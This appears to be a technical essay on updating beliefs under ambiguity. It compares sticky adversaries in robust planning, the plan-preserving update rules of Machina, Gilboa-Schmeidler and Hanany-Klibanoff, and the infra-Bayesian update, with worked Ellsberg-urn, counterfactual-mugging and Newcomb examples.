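Iyengar proved that for state-action rectangular sets, an adversary gains nothing from choosing again at each step if the agent sees the state. The agent has a best policy that needs no memory, so the adversary has no reason to change its first choice. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that this result fails when the agent has only partial information about the state.

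They call an adversary's choice sticky if the adversary must keep to it from then on. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, so the adversary must commit from the start. Wind changes during the flight, so the adversary can choose again at each step. An intermediate case is a city that tries out several positions for its drone monitors before fixing them.

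Bovy and colleagues construct a problem with a state-action rectangular set in which the agent can secure $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ if the adversary commits to its choice, but only $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ if the adversary can choose again. An agent that can't see the state has to rely on its memory of earlier observations. An adversary that can change its choice can also use what it saw earlier to do more damage.

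The order of play can matter much more. In another of their examples, which is fully observable but not rectangular, the adversary sets a probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If it sees the agent's action first, it sets $p$ to 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the agent gets 30. If it must choose first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 150. These examples were built to prove that the assumptions matter, so the gaps don't show how large the effect would be for a real drone.

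Bovy and colleagues analyse all these cases together by translating robust planning under partial observation into a two-player game in which each player may have private information. The state of the game includes any choices that the adversary can no longer change. They prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the number of steps is finite, so the agent has an optimal policy for each version of the adversary. The result also covers fully observable problems with non-rectangular sets. They leave open whether an equilibrium exists for discounted problems without a final step.

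## Update rules that keep the original plan

A rectangular set stops the agent from changing its mind, but also removes its preference for known odds in menu A. The agent can instead keep its original set of priors and give up consequentialism. Its preferences after "not green" then depend on the plan it made, and therefore on what green would have paid.

### Risks already borne

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) is the best-known defence of this approach. It concerns agents that know all the odds but don't maximise expected utility. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) retells one of its examples. A mother has an indivisible treat and would be equally happy for her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin to have it, but she would rather toss a coin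 than choose between them. She announces that Abigail gets the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin suggests that she toss again, since she prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

Under consequentialism, Benjamin would be right. He could also repeat his argument after every toss he lost.

Machina argues that if an agent's preferences about one branch depend on what happens in others, they still do after the other branches become impossible. The agent has already borne the risk of ending up in those branches, much as it might have consumed a good. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises his position as saying that the agent's later preferences are its earlier ones, conditioned on the risk it has borne, so its earlier and later choices always coincide. In the urn, an agent that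 planned to bet on "blue or green" has already benefited from the hedge on green, even though the hedge didn't pay.

The mother's refusal is persuasive partly because of fairness. A consequentialist could agree with her by counting a treat that Abigail wins in a fair toss as a different outcome from one she gets through favouritism. The urn bets involve no such difference, because a winning bet on red pays one unit whatever green would have paid. Machina explains what an agent must do to stay faithful to its earlier preferences, but someone who thinks that only the remaining payoffs matter will ask why the agent should still follow those preferences.

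### Filling in the missing payoff

One way to derive later preferences from earlier ones is to imagine some payoff in the states that the agent has ruled out. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler defined a family of update rules in this way, one for each act $h$:

$$f \succsim_E g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f_E h \succsim g_E h,$$

where $f_E h$ pays the same as $f$ if $E$ occurs and the same as $h$ if it doesn't. The choice of $h$ matters because a common payoff doesn't cancel for an ambiguity-averse agent.

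Suppose $h$ pays $x$ on green, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Beforehand, the agent values a bet on red plus this payoff at $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{x}{6}$, and a bet on blue plus the same payoff at $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{x}{2}$. After learning "not green", it therefore prefers red if $x$ is below 1/2 and blue if $x$ is above 1/2.

In the Dempster-Shafer rule, $h$ is the best possible prize. According to Pires, Gilboa and Schmeidler think this choice suits a pessimist because the agent acts as if it had missed the best prize. Its preferences therefore reflect disappointment that $E$ occurred.

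All these rules still satisfy consequentialism, because $h$ is the same whatever the agent had planned. To keep its plan, the agent can set $h$ to what the plan would have paid, a rule Machina and Schmeidler proposed in 1992. In the urn, $x$ is then 1 in menu A and 0 in menu B, so the agent stays with blue in A and red in B.

However, the updated agent no longer follows the maxmin rule. If its plan would have paid 1 on green, it prefers one unit on blue, which it values at 2/3, to one unit on red, which it values at 1/2. Adding a sure unit to both bets, payable on red and blue, raises the bet on red to 4/3 but the bet on blue to only 7/6, so the preference reverses. A maxmin agent's preference can't reverse this way, because a sure unit raises the value of every bet by the same amount. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no maxmin update can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available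 plans that agree outside $E$, so they require it to preserve only the top of that ranking.

### Keeping the priors that support the plan

Their rule needs four inputs: the agent's preferences (its set of priors $P$ and its utilities), the event $E$, the menu $M$, and the plan $g$ that the agent chose from $M$. With payoffs in units of utility, the agent first finds the priors that support its plan:

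$$Q = \{q \in P : E_q[g] \ge E_q[f] \text{ for all } f \in M \text{ that equal } g \text{ outside } E\}.$$

It then keeps every prior that values the plan, given $E$, at least as highly as some prior in $Q$ does, and applies Bayes' rule to each:

$$P_{E,g,M} = \Big\{p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in P,\ E_p[g \mid E] \ge \min_{q \in Q} E_q[g \mid E]\Big\}.$$

To see why the plan survives, let $r$ be a prior in $Q$ that gives it its lowest value after $E$. For any alternative $f$ that pays the same outside $E$,

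$$\min_p E_p[f \mid E] \;\le\; E_r[f \mid E] \;\le\; E_r[g \mid E] \;=\; \min_p E_p[g \mid E],$$

where $p$ ranges over the surviving priors. The middle step holds because $r$ supports $g$. The agent may also keep fewer priors, as long as a prior that gives $g$ its lowest value after $E$ is still one that supports it. The formula above gives the largest set that works.

In menu A, the agent planned to bet on "blue or green" rather than "red or green". A prior supports this plan if it makes blue at least as likely as red, which means $b \ge 1/3$. In menu B, the agent planned to bet on red, which a prior supports if $b \le 1/3$.

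| Menu | Plan | Blue balls in the surviving urns | Red after "not green" | Blue after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "blue or green" | 30 to 45 | worth 2/5 | worth 1/2 |
| B | "red" | 15 to 30 | worth 1/2 | worth 1/3 |

The agent keeps both plans and both of Ellsberg's choices. Full updating would make the agent abandon its plan in menu B, even though it would still prefer red to blue there, because Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent randomise. Beforehand, the agent values red at 1/3 and a coin toss between the two bets at 1/4. After full updating, it values red at 2/5 and the coin toss at 1/2, so it would switch from red to the coin toss.

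Hanany and Klibanoff prove that their rule works for any set of priors and any event that every prior gives positive probability. If the set is rectangular for the announcement, the rule discards no priors and coincides with full Bayesian updating.

The plan remains a best choice, but it may no longer be the only one. Suppose the agent can mix two plans that both pay 1 on green. The first also pays 3/2 on red and 3/2 on blue, while the second pays 3 on red and nothing on blue. The agent's best mixture pays 2 on red and 1 on blue. After "not green", the first plan is better than this mixture if the lowest surviving probability of red is below 1/2, and the second is better if it is above 1/2. The mixture therefore remains a best choice only if that probability is exactly 1/2, but then all the mixtures tie and the agent no longer strictly prefers the one it chose. No maxmin update can avoid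 such ties in general.

### Other models of ambiguity, and robust control

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to nearly all continuous, monotonic preferences that satisfy uncertainty aversion, and to models based on regret. A plan is best when some set of relative weights on the states separates the available plans from those the agent would like more. The plan remains best after $E$ if the updated preferences and the plans still available share such weights.

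For the smooth ambiguity model, this leads to a rule that changes the weights on the priors instead of discarding any. In their example, translated to the colours used here, an urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red, and the agent gives equal weight to there being 20 or 40 blue balls. After "not green", Bayes' rule lowers the weight on 20 blue balls from 0.5 to about 0.417. Under the smooth rule, with an exponential $\phi$, the new weight is about 0.459 if the agent planned to bet on red and 0.376 if it planned to bet on "blue or green". Among a large class of reweightings of Bayes' rule, only this one keeps the original plan, and the order in which information arrives doesn't affect its result.

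The extension also covers the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. An agent with these preferences has one reference distribution and guards against others, but gives less weight to those far from it. Under a large set of plan-keeping rules, the agent should update by applying Bayes' rule to the reference distribution. This makes sense because multiplier preferences obey the sure-thing principle, so the update doesn't have to preserve any influence from payoffs outside the observed event.

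Hansen and Sargent's robust control, in which a decision-maker looks for policies that perform well even if its model is somewhat wrong, is consistent in a more limited way. Hanany and Klibanoff cite Epstein and Schneider's observation that it guarantees only that the chosen plan remains optimal. The agent may still reverse its ranking of two plans it rejected. This is harmless while the agent can follow its chosen plan, but if something prevents that, the guarantee doesn't cover its choice among the remaining plans.

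Robust control compares the chosen plan with every alternative that pays the same outside $E$, including alternatives that were never available. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no maxmin update rule can meet even this condition in general, so they compare the plan only with options the agent had.

### Why free information does no harm

An agent that keeps its plan has no reason to refuse free information, because it can always carry out a plan that ignores the information. This argument only requires the agent to value plans the same way with and without the observation, and then stick to the best one, whereas Good's theorem requires it to maximise expected utility.

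In menu A, if the agent expects the announcement, it plans to keep "blue or green" after either outcome, so the announcement neither helps nor harms it. The same is true when information dilates its beliefs. In the example of two urns with an unknown mix of marbles, where a bet pays 3 on black and loses 1 on white, the best plan is to bet on whichever urn the coin selects. When the agent learns which urn that is, it keeps only the priors that give black at least a 1/4 chance in that urn. The bet's worst expected value is then 0, the same as declining, so the agent can stay with the bet.

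Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that an agent choosing an update rule in advance would want one that leads it to follow its original plans, because no other kind of rule does better by the agent's initial valuation.

The guarantee covers only options that the agent planned for. Suppose it holds the ticket that pays 1 if the second of Walley's two coins lands heads, and it doesn't expect a chance to sell it. Its menu contains only one plan, which every prior supports, so the rule keeps all the priors. After the first toss, the ticket's worst-case value is 0, and the agent will accept a surprise offer of 0.05, although it valued the ticket at 1/2 before the toss. If it had foreseen the offer, its menu would have included selling, and it would have kept only the priors that support keeping the ticket.

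### Memory, menus and commitment

Wakker objects that under this approach an agent's decision depends on everything that might have happened in the past but didn't. He reports that Machina accepts this for a complete analysis, but suggests that the agent may ignore branches from long ago if their effect on the distant future has faded.

Hanany and Klibanoff's maxmin rule needs less memory than the objection suggests. It compares the plan only with alternatives that pay the same outside $E$, so payoffs outside $E$ don't affect the comparison. In menu A, the agent must remember that it planned to bet on blue and could have chosen red, but it can forget what green would have paid. It can also ignore any option that is never better than another within $E$ and sometimes worse. The smooth rule needs more memory because its new weights depend on the plan's expected value under each prior, which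 includes payoffs the agent can no longer receive.

The dependence on the menu is harder to defend. A single surviving urn with 30 blue balls would preserve the plans in both menu A and menu B, so those menus alone don't force the agent's beliefs to differ. But for the earlier plan that pays 2 on red and 1 on blue and green, the lowest surviving probability of red had to be exactly 1/2. The agent could also reach that plan by mixing two others that pay 1 on green. One pays 14/9 on both red and blue, and the other pays 22/9 on red and 4/9 on blue. The lowest surviving probability of red must then be exactly 5/9. The agent has the same priors, plan and evidence in both cases, but must hold different beliefs because it rejected different options.

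Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent's beliefs can be made independent of which of several equally good plans it chose, but not of the menu. Making them independent of the chosen plan can remove all ambiguity. In one of their examples with three states, the probability of the first state after the observation ranges from 0.125 to 0.6 under one of the tied plans, and from 0.6 to 7/9 under another. Beliefs that work for all the tied plans must give that state a probability of exactly 0.6.

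Wakker argues that an option's value should not depend on its competitors. In his example, a coin toss determines which of two choices the agent faces. On heads it can choose $X$ (an even chance of 112 dollars), $Y$ (an even chance of 100 dollars) or $Z$ (40 dollars for certain). On tails it can choose $A$ (the same as $Y$) or $B$ (the same as $Z$). The agent likes certainty enough that its best plan is $X$ with $A$ and its second best is $Z$ with $B$, which guarantees 40 dollars. After heads, an agent that holds $A$ fixed ranks $Y$ above $Z$. If $X$ had never been available, the agent would have planned $Z$ with $B$ and would choose $Z$ over $Y$.

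Wakker's alternative is to value each remaining option together with whatever choice on tails would have suited it best:

$$V_E(R) = \max_C V(RC),$$

where $RC$ is the plan to choose $R$ on heads and $C$ on tails. This leads to the same choices as following the original plan, and an option's value no longer depends on what else was available on heads. It still depends on what was available on tails. Wakker says that readers who find this undesirable should question the policy of keeping to earlier plans, not his analysis of it.

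The marble example shows why menu-dependent beliefs are awkward. The coin that selected the first urn gave no information about its contents, but the agent discards the priors under which black has a chance below 1/4 there. If the coin had selected the second urn, the agent would have discarded a different group. Hanany and Klibanoff themselves note that, psychologically, dynamic consistency can be seen as a kind of rationalisation. The agent keeps the priors that let it endorse its plan, so they are a poor guide to what it has learned and a poor basis for valuing an offer that the plan didn't cover.

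A critic could add that the rule only restates commitment. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that an agent can't keep to such plans without a binding device, while Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen argue that it can. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rule as a way to implement McClennen's resolute choice while the agent still acts on its current preferences at every point. But the agent derives those preferences from the plan, so it must first find the best plan for the whole problem, and it can't use backward induction to find it. For choices the plan covers, the rule only recommends carrying it out. Its main contribution there is to show that the agent can do this as a maxmin agent with Bayesian beliefs, and how much of its ambiguity it must give up.

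## The infra-Bayesian update

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent sticks to its plan by discarding some of its priors, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps every prior and records how likely each one made the observation and what the plan would have earned under it if the observation had not occurred. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (writing as Vanessa and Diffractor) proposed this rule in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They now call its notation obsolete and recommend Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb's sequence doesn't discuss updating, so the update below follows the 2020 posts. The later examples follow Gelb.

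### Environments that no hypothesis describes

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that learn about a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A Bayesian agent shifts weight among its hypotheses as evidence arrives. If the true hypothesis initially had some weight, the agent's predictions eventually match what it observes, but this is not guaranteed if the true hypothesis is missing.

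In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. But the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every long run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up. It corrects itself slowly and stays wrong for longer each time.

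Adding more hypotheses can't fully solve the problem. An agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can perform, and the real world contains the agent along with much else.

Kosoy and Appel instead let a hypothesis be a set of distributions. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that such a set can express one property of the world and leave the rest open. For example, if the hypothesis is that every second bit in a sequence is zero, the set contains every distribution that makes this certain, however the other bits behave. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight, as a Bayesian does, and values a plan at the weighted average of its worst-case values under each hypothesis.

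The hypothesis can also leave open what another agent will do. In another of Gelb's examples, a predictor called Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and for each question both answers are equally likely to be correct. Bob gains 1.1 if he answers correctly, loses 1 if he doesn't, and may decline to answer. He is a Bayesian who assumes that his answers don't affect the truth, so he thinks each bet is worth 0.05. But Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever it can. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.475 per bet on average. An agent whose set allows every way Omega might pick the question declines to bet.

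### Measures with a constant attached

These sets are still ordinary sets of priors, and full Bayesian updating would still make the agent abandon its plans. Diffractor and Vanessa show what is missing with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- "Copy" pays 1 if the agent names the side that landed and 0 otherwise.
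- "Reverse heads" pays 1/2 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Suppose the agent plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails. That part of its plan contributes 1/2 to its expected utility in the first environment and 1/4 in the second. The coin then lands heads.

| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
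|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/4 + 0 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "tails" | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 | 1/2 |

The agent's initial valuation ranks saying "tails" above the other answer. An agent that considers only what can still happen finds the two answers equally good, because each pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so maximum likelihood doesn't rule out either one. To keep preferring "tails", the agent must remember the 1/2 and the 1/4.

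An **a-measure** stores this information as a pair $(m, c)$. The measure $m$ gives each state a non-negative weight, but the weights need not add up to one. The constant $c$ is also non-negative and represents utility from cases that the agent has ruled out. (The 2020 posts write $b$ for the constant, but $b$ is already the chance of blue here.) With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a set $H$ of a-measures values an act with utility $f$ at

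$$V_H(f) = \min_{(m,c) \in H} \big( m(f) + c \big),$$

where $m(f)$ is the sum of $f$ over the states, weighted by $m$. A prior $p$ is the pair $(p, 0)$, so for an ordinary set of priors this is the maxmin rule.

An **infradistribution** is a closed, convex set of this kind that gives the worst possible act a value of 0 and the best possible act a value of 1. It also contains every pair that could be added without changing the value of any act. Some of the added pairs have negative weights, but they never determine a value on their own. With these additions, any two different infradistributions assign different values to at least one act.

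Kosoy prefers to define an infradistribution by the values it gives to acts. $V$ must satisfy a continuity condition, run from 0 to 1 as above, never fall when an act improves in some state, and be concave, so that a mixture of acts is worth at least the average of their values. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which a mixture is worth exactly the average.

### The update, step by step

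Let $g$ be the off-event payoff, and let $f_E g$ again be the act that pays $f$ if $E$ occurs and $g$ if it doesn't. When the agent observes $E$, it changes every pair $(m, c)$ in four steps:

1. It cuts the measure down to the states in $E$, leaving $m_E$.
2. It adds the expected off-event payoff under $m$, which is $m(0_E g)$, to the constant.
3. It subtracts $V_H(0_E g)$, the amount guaranteed even if the agent gets nothing in $E$, from every constant.
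4. It divides the weights and constants by a common number, so that the best possible act is again worth 1.

In one formula,

$$(m, c) \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{P_g(E)}\Big(m_E,\; c + m(0_E g) - V_H(0_E g)\Big), \qquad P_g(E) = V_H(1_E g) - V_H(0_E g).$$

The updated value of an act is therefore

$$V_{E,g}(f) = \frac{V_H(f_E g) - V_H(0_E g)}{V_H(1_E g) - V_H(0_E g)}.$$

The off-event payoff cancels when there is a single prior, reducing the formula to Bayes' rule, but usually not when there are several. Even then, neither $V_H(0_E g)$ nor the denominator depends on $f$, so the agent ranks acts after $E$ exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff's maxmin rule ensures only that the plan ranked best beforehand is still best after $E$.

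### The urn after "not green"

Green would have paid 1 in menu A and 0 in menu B. The table shows the update for the two most extreme urns. Weights are listed with red first and blue second.

| | Menu A, 15 blue | Menu A, 45 blue | Menu B, 15 blue | Menu B, 45 blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after the cut | 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Payoff moved from green | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
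| After subtracting the guaranteed amount | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common divisor | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Final weights | 2/5, 1/5 | 2/5, 3/5 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1 |
| Final constant | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 4/5 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bet on blue | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The agent takes the lower value in each menu. In menu A, it values red at 2/5 and blue at 3/5, so it stays with "blue or green". In menu B, it values red at 2/3 and blue at 1/3, so it stays with red. It makes both of Ellsberg's choices beforehand and carries both out.

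Full Bayesian updating values red at 2/5 and blue at 1/3 in both menus. It divides each prior by that prior's own probability of "not green", which is 1/2 for the urn with 15 blue balls and 5/6 for the urn with 45. This removes the evidence about which urn better predicted "not green". The infra-Bayesian agent divides both priors by the same number, so the urn with 45 blue balls keeps 5/3 times as much total weight as the other. The agent's constant term still accounts for the payoff on green, which preserves the hedge.

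However, the new numbers are not estimates of what the urn contains. As long as payoffs stay between 0 and 1, the agent in menu B now judges every bet by the urn with 15 blue balls, because more blue balls can never make a bet worse when green pays nothing. It therefore behaves like an ordinary expected-utility agent that is certain of the urn that made "not green" least likely. In menu A, it behaves as if it were certain of the urn with 45 blue balls. In each menu, the agent would already have used that urn before the update to judge plans with the same payoff on green.

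### Updating several hypotheses at once

An agent with several hypotheses updates each one separately and then adjusts their weights. If hypothesis $i$ had weight $w_i$, its new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_g^i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_g^j(E)},$$

where $P_g^i(E)$ is the divisor for that hypothesis. This looks like Bayes' rule, and it is Bayes' rule if every hypothesis is a single distribution. For a set of distributions, $P_g^i(E)$ isn't the probability of $E$. It is the difference that getting the best instead of the worst payoff in $E$ makes to the value of the whole plan, and it therefore measures how much is at stake.

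Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the usual ambiguous urn and to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. The known urn has a divisor of 2/3 in both menus, while the ambiguous urn has a divisor of 5/6 in menu A and 1/2 in menu B. After "not green", the weight on the ambiguous urn rises to 5/9 in menu A but falls to 3/7 in menu B. The same observation therefore moves the agent towards different hypotheses depending on what green would have paid.

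This is right for carrying out the plan. In menu A, the updated mixture values blue at 5/9 and red at 4/9, which matches the original preference for "blue or green". But these weights don't show which urn the agent now thinks is more likely.

The update does avoid a fault of maximum-likelihood updating, whose result can depend on the order of the evidence. If $g$ stays the same, updating on one event and then on another gives the same result as updating once on both. In Kovach's example with four states, a maximum-likelihood agent gave state 1 a probability of either 1/2 or 2/3, depending on how it learned that the state was 1 or 2. An infra-Bayesian agent whose plan pays 1 in the other two states values a bet on state 1 at 1/2 either way.

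### What Gilboa and Schmeidler had already defined

The 2020 posts listed a dynamically consistent update rule among their innovations. Kosoy later wrote that an equivalent rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. The formula for $V_{E,g}$ confirms this. After $E$, the agent prefers $f$ to $f'$ exactly when it preferred $f_E g$ to $f'_E g$ beforehand. Gilboa and Schmeidler defined the same family of updates, with $h$ in place of $g$.

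The urn's numbers fit this too. With an off-event payoff of 1, the formula gives an event's Dempster-Shafer lower probability, and with a payoff of 0, it gives the naive Bayes number. Asano and Kojima compared these two members of the family.

The equivalence needs one qualification, because the 1993 rules, as Pires describes them, fix $h$ in advance. An agent that always used a payoff of 1 would therefore still abandon its plan in menu B. To be sure of keeping its plan, the agent can set $g$ to the payoff that plan would have given. This choice of $g$ makes the update dynamically consistent and follows the approach Machina defended in 1989, while the form of the update comes from the 1993 paper.

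Kosoy and Appel's version introduced a-measures, which can represent some things that sets of priors can't. Suppose green would have paid 1/2. After the agent observes "not green", the urn with 15 blue balls is represented by weights of 1/2 and 1/4 with a constant of 1/4, and the urn with 45 by weights of 1/2 and 3/4 with no constant.

| Act after "not green" | 15 blue | 45 blue | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
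| 1/2 on red | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 on blue | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 on red, plus a sure 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| 1/2 on blue, plus a sure 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The sure payment reverses the agent's preference between red and blue. This can't happen with ordinary priors, but here the payment adds 3/8 for one urn and 5/8 for the other. The updated set can therefore hold everything the agent needs, and the agent can update it again without going back to its original priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition refers back to the original preferences at each update.

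Measures whose total weight differs from one also have precedents. A commenter on *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's sequence, points out that the measures used there correspond to the weighted probability distributions that Joseph Halpern has studied. Halpern and Samantha Leung use them to minimise regret, whereas infra-Bayesian agents minimise the worst expected loss. Kosoy sees the main novelty as combining sets of distributions with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

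### Counterfactual mugging

The update is also useful in problems where someone predicts what the agent will do. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000 only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the money.

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, the agent loses 100 dollars by paying and gains nothing. Gelb notes that two standard theories recommend refusing at that point. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect given that one does it. The agent already knows how the coin landed, so neither theory gives it a reason to pay.

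On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, losing 100 dollars is 0, no change is about 0.01, and gaining 10,000 dollars is 1. When the agent sees heads, the infra-Bayesian update restricts its measure to the heads half of the possibilities and moves the value of tails into the constant. If the agent's policy is to pay, the constant is 1/2 and heads adds nothing, for a total of 0.50. If its policy is to refuse, each half contributes about 0.005, for a total of about 0.01, so the agent pays. Subtracting the same amount from both totals and dividing both by the same amount doesn't change the comparison.

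In the urn example, the bet the agent chose after "not green" had no effect on what it would have received if the draw had been green. Here, the constant depends on what the agent does now, so its hypothesis must specify what could happen under each whole policy. Diffractor and Vanessa call such a hypothesis a belief function. It assigns a set of a-measures over histories to every policy.

The agent also needs a way to arrive at such a hypothesis. Reinforcement learning normally models an environment that responds to the agent's actions, not to its policy. Kosoy and Appel address this with what they call the Nirvana trick. The agent allows for any prediction, but assumes that it will receive an infinite or maximal reward if its action ever contradicts the prediction. A false prediction then never determines the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor were always right. The agent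 will never see the assumed reward fail to arrive, because a perfect predictor makes no false predictions.

Gelb's version replaces this reward with a contradiction. It uses losses from 0 to 1 instead of utilities, and **contributions**, which are measures with a total weight of at most one. A closed, convex set of contributions is a **supracontribution** if it contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, including the zero contribution. The agent judges a policy by its highest expected loss over the set. If a contribution's total weight is less than one, the missing weight is the probability of a contradiction and adds no loss, so no separate constant is needed. For the urn in menu A, this gives the same result as the a-measures, whose constants exactly made up for their missing weight.

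For counterfactual mugging, the model allows the mugger to have predicted either policy. The expected losses are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Mugger predicted "pay" | Mugger predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

If the mugger predicted "pay" and the agent refuses after heads, the heads branch is a contradiction and adds nothing to the loss. After tails, the agent gets its 10,000 dollars, which is a loss of zero. Each policy's worst case is that the mugger predicted it correctly, so the agent pays.

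### What pseudocausality requires

This method works only if the agent would have some chance of contradicting a false prediction. In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers an opaque box and a clear box containing 1,000 dollars. It put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the clear one. The agent's choice always contradicts a false prediction, and the infra-Bayesian agent takes only the opaque box.

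In another variant, both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees a full box and can't show that the prediction was wrong. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* compares the true losses with those in the agent's model.

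| If the large box is empty | If it is full | True loss | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes it alone | takes it alone | 0 | 1 |
| takes both | takes it alone | 0 | 0.999 |
| takes it alone | takes both | 1 | 1 |
| takes both | takes both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the model, the agent expects the box to be empty whatever its policy, so it takes both boxes when it sees that the box is empty and is indifferent to what it would do if the box were full. It may therefore miss the million dollars.

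Gelb's condition for avoiding this is **pseudocausality**. It holds if there is a best policy $\pi^*$ such that any other policy is equally good if it differs from $\pi^*$ only in situations that never arise under that other policy. The last two policies in the table violate the condition, because each differs from one of the best policies only in what the agent does with a full box, and neither ever leads to a full box. Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition, because the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy is.

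If pseudocausality holds, the lowest achievable loss in the model approaches that in the real problem as the agent repeats the problem and gives later rounds nearly the same weight as early ones. Policies that are optimal in the model in this limit are also optimal in the real problem.

A little noise can restore the right answer in the model, so that taking only the full box becomes the best policy over enough rounds. Suppose that when Omega expects an agent to take both boxes, it still fills the box by mistake with probability 0.01. An agent that would take only the full box then has a chance in each round to prove a false prediction wrong. The probability that the prediction is never proved wrong is about 0.37 over 100 rounds and about 0.007 over 500.

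Kosoy describes pseudocausality to Filan as a kind of fairness condition, since one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. That defence is less convincing for the transparent boxes, because Omega doesn't punish the agent for how it reasons, and a person who reliably takes only the full box gets the million. The failure seems to be a limit of the model, though it matters less if predictors are imperfect and the problem recurs.

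### What the agent has to know

Because $g$ is what the agent's own plan would have yielded, the agent must know what it would have done if $E$ had not occurred. In the coin example, if it would have said "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 and 1/4 instead of 1/2 and 1/4, and its better answer after heads would be "heads".

The update can preserve a bad plan as well as a good one. The ticket discussed earlier pays 1 if the second of Walley's two fair tosses lands heads. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would sell it to a surprise buyer for 0.05 after the first toss. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees heads, and assumes it would have kept the ticket after tails, refuses to sell because keeping the ticket in both cases is worth 1/2 beforehand, while selling it for 0.05 only after heads is worth 0.025.

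But suppose the buyer offers 0.60 after either result. Before the result is known, the plan to sell after either result is worth 0.60, the plan to keep the ticket after either result is worth 0.50, and a plan to sell after only one result is worth 0.30. If the agent assumes it would keep the ticket after tails, it should also keep it after heads, and vice versa, even though selling after either result is worth more. An agent that updates as it goes therefore still has to compare whole plans first, or it may settle on a poor one.

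The update can also fail altogether, because the last step divides by $P_g(E)$, which may be zero. It is zero when nothing the agent does after $E$ can raise its worst case. Suppose the urn may hold any number of blue balls from 0 to 60, and the agent's plan pays nothing unless the ball is blue. Since the urn may hold no blue balls, even a win on blue is worth zero in the worst case, so the agent can't update when it sees a blue ball. If the plan had paid 1 on the other colours, the agent could have updated on the same observation.

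Bayes' rule is also undefined when a single prior gives the observed event probability zero, but then the observation has refuted the prior. Here, most of the priors in the set allowed for a blue ball. If the agent has other hypotheses, it drops the one that failed and acts on the rest. This means it can drop a hypothesis because the hypothesis offered it nothing to gain, even though the evidence hasn't ruled it out.

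### Why an earlier valuation should bind a later one

A consequentialist critic can accept all the mathematics and still ask why the agent shouldn't act on its present view. The mugging example makes this objection especially clear. The agent knows that the coin landed heads and that it will never receive the 10,000 dollars, yet it pays 100 dollars because its earlier valuation included both outcomes. The agent in the two-environment example likewise treats two answers as unequal, though they are equal when judged only by the remaining possibilities.

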